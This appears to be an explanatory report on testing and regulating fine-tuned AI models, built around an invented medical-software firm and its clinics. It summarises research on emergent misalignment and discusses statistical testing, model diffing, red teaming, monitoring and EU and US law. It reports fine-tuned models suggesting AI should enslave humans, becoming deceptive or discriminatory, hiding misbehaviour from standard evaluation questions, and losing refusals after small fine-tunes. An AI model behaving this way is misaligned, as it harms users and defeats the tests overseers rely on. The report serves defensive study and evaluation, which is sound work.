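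The medical-software firm could save more time than a national toolkit can, because its customers all use nearly the same product. It could build one test copy with invented patients, write the attacks and urgency cases with clinicians, and give the package to every clinic. Each clinic would then add its own permissions, booking rules and languages. If the package took 500 hours to build and each clinic needed 15 hours to adapt and run it, 1,000 clinics would need 15,500 hours instead of 75,000. The firm would also see when many clinics reported the same failure, and it could retrain the model, which the clinics can't do.

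## Looking for failures nobody listed

The medical-software firm's test package can only cover failures that somebody thought of in advance, such as leaked records, missed emergencies and cancelled appointments. People who work on AI safety use the term "unknown unknowns" for failures that nobody has imagined. Fine-tuning produced a striking one in 2025, and researchers have since studied it in enough detail to show which tests would have missed it.

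### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. On one set of questions it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the *Nature* version of the study. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

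Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of models for comparison, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One set learned from secure answers to the same coding requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so neither training on code nor the insecure code itself was enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, while one that supplies it on request need not be, and that the model generalises from this.

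The 20 per cent figure exaggerates how often this happens, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers selected for showing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

No organisation in the value chain would normally have found this. OpenAI could not have found it before release, because the original model did not behave this way. A fine-tuner would have checked whether the code ran, and a careful one would have checked it for security flaws, but neither check involves asking the model about philosophy. A benchmark of harmful requests tests whether a model refuses them, but one of the eight questions comes from a user who says "Hey I feel bored", which a model has no reason to refuse. To find the problem, someone had to ask the fine-tuned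 model ordinary questions on unrelated subjects and read the answers.

### What later studies have added

Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong advice about cars gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which matters because a firm is more likely to overlook subtle errors in its data. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only once three quarters of the code examples were.

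Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open-weight models, comparing how each behaved after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Only two became misaligned from the insecure code in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so a fine-tuner could often avoid the problem by stopping early. Training on reckless medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 models, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned. That result is partly unsurprising, because some test questions were about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data.

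*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and leaves out test questions from the field the model was trained on. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that such training rarely affects smaller models. But discrimination still rose by 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A tester who relied on the original questions, now the best-known test for an unexpected failure, would have missed the rise in discrimination.

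Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how strongly it was affected. A model with 14 billion parameters was the most affected, and the two newest models were the least. One of these barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only some of its parts. The other still became noticeably more deceptive. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not check whether the effect of insecure code is stronger above 200 billion.

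Some researchers doubt the effect is as robust as it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but this apparent recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also stressed that the failure comes from a particular kind of training and does not arise spontaneously in the commercial models most people use.

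The case shows that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on subjects nobody thought to check. This matters to the medical-software firm even though its model, trained on replies from competent clinic staff, probably won't recommend robbing banks.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the firm gives its assistant 1,000 varied test conversations and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

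$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{1{,}000}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the assistant, for a total of 100,000 conversations a day. A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 300 failures a day, and the perfect test result does not rule that out. The true number may be far lower, even zero. To bring the upper bound down to 3 failures a day, the firm would need 100,000 tests without a failure.

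Whoever reviews the replies can also miss failures nobody listed, so a result of "no failures" means only that the reviewer noticed none. For example, an automatic judge told to look for wrong doses and leaked records could pass a reply that subtly discourages a patient from seeing a doctor.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

A second calculation uses the failures that testers have already found. Suppose the firm has collected 400 failures and sorted them by kind, and 60 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

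$$\frac{\text{failures of a kind seen once}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{60}{400} = 15\%$$

This works because any one of the 400 failures could have arrived last. It would then have been a new kind of failure only if no other example of it was already on the list, which is true of 60 of the 400. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

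If the assistant fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, 100,000 conversations a day produce 100 failures, and about 15 of those would at first be of kinds the firm has never seen. The estimate doesn't measure how serious those failures would be, and it depends on how finely the firm sorts its failures. If the firm counts wrong doses of each drug as a separate kind, rather than counting "wrong dose" as one kind, it will have many kinds with only one example instead of few.

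With only 400 failures, the estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however the kinds are distributed. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{N}}$$

For $N = 400$ this is about 26 percentage points, so the true figure is guaranteed only to be below about 41 per cent. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but 15 per cent is still an estimate.

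### When tests differ from real use

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and come from the same mixture of conversations as real use. Suppose all 1,000 tests were in English, but 5 per cent of real conversations are in Polish and the assistant fails in a tenth of those. That makes 500 failures a day, which exceeds the rule of three's upper bound of 300 because the tests behind that bound covered only English. The Good–Turing estimate has the same problem. If a red team found the 400 failures by attacking the assistant, the 15 per cent applies only to further attacks of the same sort, and most patients don't attack the assistant.

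Dubiński and colleagues show how badly this can mislead a tester. They studied models that were trained on some misaligned data but seemed safe when asked the standard questions, then changed the questions to resemble the training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

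| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3%, when told to answer in a Python template |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.4%, with the same template |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1%, when the question mentioned a class |
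| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% for a user bored on a road trip | 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip |

For the recipe models, Dubiński and colleagues took 100 answers to each of eight ordinary questions and found none misaligned. A tester who treated these as 800 independent tests would put the rate of misaligned answers below 0.4 per cent, but the rate for a user on a fishing trip was more than 20 times that limit. The third row also shows that one of the original study's two comparison datasets was not harmless after all, at least for GPT-4.1.

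When the medical-software firm tests for unexpected behaviour, it should therefore write some of its unrelated questions in the style of its training data, for example as a message to a clinic with an appointment reference at the top.

### Searching without a list

One way to find unlisted failures is to give the assistant to people who know things the testers don't, without telling them what to look for. A pharmacist might notice that it recommends a medicine the local hospital stopped using last year. A deaf patient might find that it keeps telling her to phone. The clinics could ask 20 patients, two interpreters and a few receptionists to use the test copy for a week on their own everyday problems and write down anything that bothers them. Technical staff are a poor substitute, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites work showing that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge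 of languages, history, law or ethics.

Nobody can say how much open-ended testing has covered, and the 20 patients may miss a serious failure. If the clinics also want to estimate the failure rate, they need a separate random sample of ordinary conversations.

Comparing two versions of a model is more systematic. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, without having to specify a failure in advance. They gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, and their program grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives more harmful advice". A judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts.

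The method detected harmful advice from a small Qwen model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, even though the harmful advice appeared on only about 17 of the 500 fresh prompts (3.4 per cent). It also showed that the model's replies were about a seventh as long as before fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found style changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

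The method failed on a Gemma model that some of the same researchers had trained for an earlier study to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, so a firm should add prompts from its own field. Kempf and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a safety audit by itself. It is still a good first step for the firm, which has both versions of the model and needs no special access to either.

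Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity into many simpler patterns, to see which patterns became stronger. One of them is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A firm that monitored this pattern could clean its data before anyone saw a harmful reply.

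However, Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. They didn't need that knowledge to find the relevant patterns among the 100 that had grown most, but they did not establish whether they would have needed it to show that those patterns caused harm. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the approach to models with different designs. They found, for example, a pattern in a Qwen model that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They suggest that such a comparison might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, but nobody tried it at the time. These methods also produce false alarms. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents an existing concept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that current tools can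 misidentify this as a new concept. Findings from these methods therefore need to be confirmed by testing.

### Launching in stages and monitoring

Once real patients use the assistant, unrealistic tests are mostly no longer a problem. But failures can now hurt someone, so the clinics should start small. For example, two clinics could use the assistant for 15 working days while a nurse reads every reply before the patient sees it. At 100 conversations per clinic per day, that gives 3,000 conversations, enough for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 1,000. The next stage could include ten clinics whose patients differ from the first group's. If the first two clinics are both in wealthy suburbs, their results are weak evidence of how the assistant will perform at an inner-city clinic where half the patients use an interpreter.

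The firm could not read every reply at 100,000 conversations a day, so it would need automatic monitoring. Suppose 100 of those conversations contain a failure. A monitor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 1,080 alarms a day, and only 7 per cent would be real. Staff who check a thousand false alarms a day soon stop checking carefully. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes this "alert fatigue", and adds that many organisations track basic technical measures but not gradual changes in quality, bias or safety.

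An automatic monitor also has the main weakness of a benchmark, because someone has to specify what it looks for. The clinics can partly avoid this by tracking what happens to patients. If the assistant told someone to rest at home and she was in hospital two days later, a doctor should read the conversation, even if the monitor didn't flag it. Staff can also read a small random sample of conversations every week. Both measures could uncover a failure that nobody had described, but they require staff to read private messages, and patients should know this.

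Monitoring has to continue for as long as the assistant is in use, because the world can change while the model's parameters stay the same. For example, a drug may be withdrawn, or a new infection may produce symptoms that the assistant treats as a cold.

### Red teaming the whole life cycle

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta) argues that most AI red teaming starts too late and looks at too little. It says that red teams originally challenged the assumptions behind a plan, while AI companies mostly use them to attack a model that already exists. It proposes red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

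At inception, a red team in the clinic example would ask whether patients need an AI assistant or whether a second receptionist would serve them better. When the firm designs the product, the team would ask what happens to urgent messages if the system goes down at night. It would check whether the training data has too few messages from patients who rarely write to clinics, and whether it includes replies based on old medical guidelines. When the clinics replace the assistant years later, the team would ask whether staff still assume that the software passes urgent messages to a nurse, even though the new product doesn't.

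These questions can uncover failures that no amount of prompting would, because the fault isn't in any of the model's replies. The researchers also want the firm to base its tests of the model on what the clinics learn about their patients, and the clinics to reconsider how they use the model if it has a weakness.

The proposal is based on experience in other fields and includes no experiment showing that red teaming at seven stages finds more failures than red teaming at one. Its authors acknowledge that it would require organisations to change how they work together, that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies by chance, and that the necessary tools don't exist yet. A hospital would also call much of what they describe risk assessment. A small clinic could reasonably skip most of the stages, but the questions about inception and retirement take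 only an afternoon to discuss.

### Reporting flaws along the chain

A clinic that finds a new failure can protect its own patients, but other products built on the same model may have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 34-author proposal for dealing with this. They observe that researchers who find flaws often tell nobody, or only one of the affected companies. Some fear legal action, because a company's terms of service may forbid the probing that reveals them.

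Under the proposal, people who find flaws would use a standard report. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and would pay rewards for finding safety problems as well as security holes. A Disclosure Coordination Center would forward the reports to everyone affected, including data suppliers, developers and the sites that host models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* supports the idea and describes how organisations could subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report marked "Llama 3.3".

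The clinics might report that version 4 of the assistant tells patients who have missed a blood-pressure tablet to take two the next day. They would give the date, the exact wording that produces the error, the clinical rule the answer breaks, and the name of the reference model. They would also state how often the error occurs, as Longpre and Appel recommend, for example in 14 of 200 attempts. They would have to remove anything that could identify a patient.

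If many products have the same flaw, sharing a report of it can help attackers before every company has fixed its own version, and some copies of an open-weight model will never be fixed. It is also hard to know whom to tell, since companies often use a general model in a product without saying so. A flaw in one fine-tuned model may not exist in another, so each recipient still has to test its own.

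### Who can see a pattern

Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in every 50,000 conversations. A clinic with 100 conversations a day would see it about once in 500 days, and would probably treat it as an isolated mistake. Across all 1,000 clinics, it would happen about twice a day. If clinics notice and report one case in ten, the firm would receive a report about every five days, which is often enough for someone to recognise a pattern. Deployers see unlisted failures first, but the firm is best placed to see that they are related, if it makes reporting easy and someone reads the reports.

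The developer could in principle see an even wider pattern, because a flaw in the reference model might also affect a bank's assistant and a school's tutoring program. But if the model is open-weight, the developer sees none of these conversations. If it hosts the model itself, it may be able to examine the conversations, subject to its agreements with customers, but it can't see that a patient went to hospital afterwards. The bank, the school and the clinics might also describe the same flaw in different words. A coordination centre could connect their reports, but only if the firm passes on what the clinics tell it, and the firm has a reason not to, because reports of a flaw could discourage new clinics from buying.

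## Who is answerable for which tests

A firm that may lose customers by reporting a flaw has a reason not to look for one. Re-testing a fine-tuned model also costs money and can delay a sale. Lawmakers, courts and the companies themselves, through their contracts, therefore have to settle who must run which test and who pays for the harm if nobody runs it.

### Whether to regulate fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: rules for fine-tuners themselves, rules that make developers guard against what fine-tuners might do, and no new rules. They focus on the EU and the UK and assume the law will regulate developers in any case.

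Rules for fine-tuners could require them to register with an authority, test the modified model, replace damaged safeguards or report incidents. The main argument for such rules is that without them, a fine-tuner can undo what the law requires of developers. If the law makes a developer train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and a fine-tuner removes the refusals, the regulator would have no power over the fine-tuner. Well-meaning firms would also know what they have to do if the rules applied to them directly. Even if fine-tuners only had to register, regulators could learn more about who modifies models and how.

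The main argument against holding fine-tuners answerable is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of them fine-tune, but a regulator would struggle to check even a fraction of them. The cost would fall most heavily on small firms, some of which would leave the market while others ignored the rules. Williams and colleagues add that a fine-tuner may know too little about the original model to find the risks it has created. This second objection is weak for the most important test in the clinic example, which compares refusals before and after fine-tuning. The medical-software firm needs both models and a set of harmful requests to run it, but doesn't need to know how the developer built the original.

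Lawmakers could instead require developers to test how their models behave after likely modifications, check who their fine-tuning customers are, or monitor what those customers train on. This would involve far fewer companies, and several developers already do some of it. But many of these measures are impractical once anyone can download the weights, and the regulator would still have no power over the fine-tuner. A company could also get around a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Developers held responsible for their customers' models may forbid most fine-tuning, or store and read customers' data to protect themselves, which would be a serious privacy problem if the data are patient messages.

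Without new rules, injured people would have to sue for compensation under tort law. Courts can apply a general duty of care to failures that legislators did not foresee, and a firm that harms nobody pays no damages. But a patient would need to prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury, while the firm holds the training data and test results. Governments could also publish voluntary guidance, which might influence what courts regard as reasonable care.

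Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and covering harmful modifications in any rules for developers. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only if enough harm occurs anyway. They acknowledge that proven cases of harm from modified models are scarce, possibly because harm is hard to trace to a modification. That difficulty is a reason not to wait for proof. A patient who receives a wrong dose has no way of knowing that somebody fine-tuned the model. Unless incident reports record fine-tuning, the harm it causes will look rare even if it is common.

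They also outline whom direct rules might cover. A fine-tuner would have duties only if the law already regulated the original model and the fine-tuner had knowingly weakened the safeguards or had another reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that the risk is acceptable. These rules probably wouldn't cover the medical-software firm, because a small model is unlikely to be regulated. Even with a regulated model, a firm that ran no tests could say it didn't know the model's refusals had weakened, which gives firms a reason not to test. A duty to run the comparison, whatever the result, would avoid this problem.

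### The least-cost avoider

A principle from the economics of accident law offers a way to choose. It assigns the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea prominent in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The cost includes finding the danger as well as removing it, added up over everyone who would have to act, so a precaution that costs each of 1,000 clinics \$500 costs \$500,000. It also has to be less than the harm it prevents. If $c_i$ is the total cost when organisation $i$ takes the precaution, $p$ is the chance of the harm and $L$ is its size, the duty goes to the organisation with the smallest $c_i$, provided that

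$$\min_i c_i < pL$$

The table applies this to three failures of the clinics' assistant, with invented costs.

| Failure | Developer | Medical-software firm | 1,000 clinics | Least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can guide someone through making a nerve agent | \$200,000, for every product built on the model | \$300,000, for its own product only | Cannot test for it | Developer |
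| Fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals | Would have to test every fine-tuner's model | \$10,000 | \$2 million, and they cannot repair the model | Firm |
| The assistant reads out a husband's test results | Cannot prevent it | \$150,000, if all the clinics use the same records software | \$500,000 | Firm or clinics, depending on the software |

For the nerve agent and the weakened refusals, the principle agrees with the earlier rule of testing where a failure is visible and the result will hold. The patients' test results are a harder case because only the clinics can see the failure, but the firm can prevent it more cheaply. Suppose that without any precaution, 50 patients a year would have their results disclosed, with harm worth \$20,000 each time. The expected loss is \$1 million a year. Each of the 1,000 clinics could pay \$500 to restrict the assistant's login to the current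 patient, which makes \$500,000 in all. Or the firm could build a standard connection with that restriction for \$50,000, and each clinic could check it for \$100, which makes \$150,000 in all. Either precaution costs less than the expected loss. If every clinic uses different records software, the firm's connection won't fit and the duty goes back to the clinics.

The principle that testing should fall to whoever can most easily prevent the harm works badly for deliberate misuse. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads it anonymously could have prevented the harm by not doing so, but authorities are unlikely to find that person. The duty has to go to someone who will comply with it. For open-weight models, that is usually the developer, which can estimate before release how dangerous an altered version could become.

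The least-cost avoider may also lack information that somebody else holds. The medical-software firm can repeat the developer's refusal test for \$10,000 only if the developer shares the test. Otherwise the firm has to write its own, and the figure in the table is too low.

### What EU law requires of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the model's testing process and results, and to give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own systems. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

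Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Many follow a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility internally: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. This is sensible because risks can go unexamined when responsibility is divided between departments, just as they can when it is divided between companies.

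These duties took effect in August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the provider of a free and open-source model does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use would disqualify it. Article 53 still requires exempt providers to have a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but neither has much to do with safety.

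The developer of a small open-weight model may therefore have no duty under Article 53 to tell the medical-software firm how it tested the model. The exception is based on the idea that a developer is already transparent if it publishes the parameters and information about the model's use. This is only partly true for safety tests, because the firm can run any test it likes on the published weights but can't learn from them which tests the developer ran or what its chemists thought of the answers.

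### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act allows for fine-tuning to produce a new model, but does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. The European Commission considers the fine-tuner the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

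The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to the European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they reflect the Commission's interpretation and will guide enforcement. The Commission still presented them as current in April 2026, and the EU's amendments to the Act that summer did not change the articles on providers' duties.

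A standard approximation for the number of operations $C$ in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces into which a program divides text. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens,

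$$C_{\text{original}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The threshold is a third of this, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the medical-software firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of patient messages, it uses

$$C_{\text{fine-tuning}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

That is 1/500,000 of the threshold. With LoRA the figure would be about a third lower, because the program still runs the text through the frozen parameters but does not calculate changes to them.

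Both training runs involve the same 8 billion parameters, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text. The Commission intended this because it wanted to treat large and small models alike. The firm would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If a patient's message and the reply total 200 tokens, that is 25 billion exchanges. At 100,000 exchanges a day across all 1,000 clinics, it would take almost 700 years to produce them.

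A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The firm's fine-tuning would still use about 70,000 times less compute than the lower threshold.

Small fine-tunes can nevertheless change a model's safety a great deal. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to make a model of the same size comply with most of the harmful requests on one benchmark. Even if each example had 500 tokens and training made ten passes over them, the fine-tune would use 10 million times less compute than the threshold for the model in this calculation. The compute used in fine-tuning is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

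The Commission chose the threshold for a different purpose, to indicate when a modification has changed what a model can do, and the amount of training is a more reasonable measure of that. It also describes the threshold as indicative, so it might still treat someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model as a provider, because the systemic risk has changed. But it expects few modifications to qualify at present.

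Lowering the threshold by a factor of 500,000 would give patients limited protection, because thousands of small firms would have to do paperwork but none would have to keep harmful compliance below a set limit. A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has duties only for its own modification. For a model without systemic risk, it mainly has to document the change and the new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the model is also open-source, the firm might not have to prepare the documentation at all.

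When a firm uses a hosted fine-tuning service, it may not be clear who made the modification. The Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. If the developer controls them, the fine-tuned model might count as a later version of the developer's own model. The developer would then be answerable for a model trained on messages it may never have read.

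### Duties for high-risk systems

A fine-tuner below the compute threshold is still subject to other laws. EU data-protection law applies to the patient messages in its training data, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products with digital elements. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring the tests the clinics need.

The Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. It also treats AI as high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. An assistant that only books appointments probably belongs to neither group, but one that tells patients how urgently their chest pain needs care may well be high-risk.

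The provider of a high-risk system must test it before launch against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. The medical-software firm plans to do something similar by deciding, before it sees any results, how large a rise in compliance with harmful requests is acceptable. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it.

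The clinics may be providers as well as deployers, because they assembled the application themselves. The European Commission notes that a company which builds a model into a system and puts that system into service may be the system's provider. The clinics could therefore have the heaviest duties in the chain, even though they have the least technical skill. Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of an existing system by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The clinics could avoid most of these duties by buying a finished assistant from the firm. The least-cost principle also favours this, since the firm can spread the cost of testing over all its customers.

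The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the duties companies owe each other more specific. When a new organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must give it enough documentation to assess whether the system complies. The original provider must also tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. An original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many will probably do so, because adding a sentence to the terms of use takes less work than cooperating for years.

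A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of many free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. This could close the gap that Article 53 leaves for small open-weight models, because their developers would have to explain more than their copyright policy. But it is hard to see how this would work when thousands of firms download a model without contacting its developer. Companies that break either rule can be fined.

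None of this helps the clinics yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties to hand over information are in the same part of the Act, so they are delayed too. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Companies can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has worked out, but for another year or more patients will depend on other laws and on what the companies agree among themselves.

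A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An assistant launched in November 2027 might avoid the rules for years. Much will depend on whether another round of fine-tuning counts as a significant design change, since it can change what the assistant refuses without changing anything the clinics would consider part of the design.

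### A ban that depends on what the system produces

Unlike the compute threshold, another part of the Omnibus applies regardless of the amount of training. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this. It also does so by selling a system without reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. A fine-tuner that sells an image generator therefore has to check what the generator produces, even if the fine-tuning took ten minutes on one computer.

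The ban is narrow and would not cover a text assistant that gives a wrong dose. But it shows that lawmakers can define a duty by a system's output and safeguards when they can describe the harm precisely. A drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests is harder to describe precisely, because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse and how often.

The ban also affects red teams, because testing whether a system will generate child abuse images can itself produce illegal material. The European Union states that the ban should not prevent red teaming done to check whether a system complies, where national law recognises such work as legitimate. Testers still have to find out whether the law in the country concerned does so.

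### The United States and voluntary commitments

The United States has no federal law that divides the testing in this way. In late 2026 the main federal arrangements are voluntary and concern the largest developers' own models and internal controls. The same is true of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading companies, several of them American, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess severe risks from their most capable models. A developer can keep these promises while a medical-software firm sells a fine-tuned model that nobody has re-tested.

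American guidance has covered more of the value chain. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed, stressed in its guidance that everyone in the chain should help manage misuse. But the guidance is voluntary, and it addresses misuse, while most of the clinics' problems are accidents.

For an American fine-tuner, the strongest pressure may come from the courts and large customers. A firm that sells a medical assistant without comparing it with the reference model would find it hard to justify the omission if the comparison takes a few days and research has repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But lawsuits come after the injury, and a small firm may be unable to pay damages. A hospital group can act sooner by refusing to buy the product until it sees the comparison results. A single clinic has much less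 bargaining power, though copying the terms that larger buyers have negotiated could help.

Under the European approach, a duty applies before anyone gets hurt, including to companies whose customers never ask about safety. But legislators have to choose a boundary in advance, and as the calculation above shows, that boundary may have little to do with the harm. American courts can take account of a tiny fine-tune's terrible effects, but only after they have occurred.

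### Who shares the work

In October 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, held a workshop with MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The participants agreed that organisations across the value chain must share responsibility for testing. According to Partnership on AI, they wanted developers to test a model thoroughly right after training, with benchmarks and red teaming. They expected fine-tuners to test again for new risks, and organisations that build models into products to keep testing as the models change.

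This division is reasonable and matches what the experiments on fine-tuning suggest. But the participants did not settle what happens when one organisation does not do its part. If the firm skips a test that the clinics rely on, both can say that responsibility was shared. Shared responsibility works only if every test has a named owner and the next organisation can see whether the owner ran it.

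The participants also recommended keeping some test questions private, because public ones may end up in training data and a model can then learn to do well on them. But if the developer keeps its best questions secret, the firm cannot repeat the test on its own version of the model. A third party, such as a benchmark organisation, could solve this by holding the questions and running them on both the original model and the firm's version. The firm would receive the two scores without seeing the questions, and nobody could train a model to pass.

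### What each organisation should hand over

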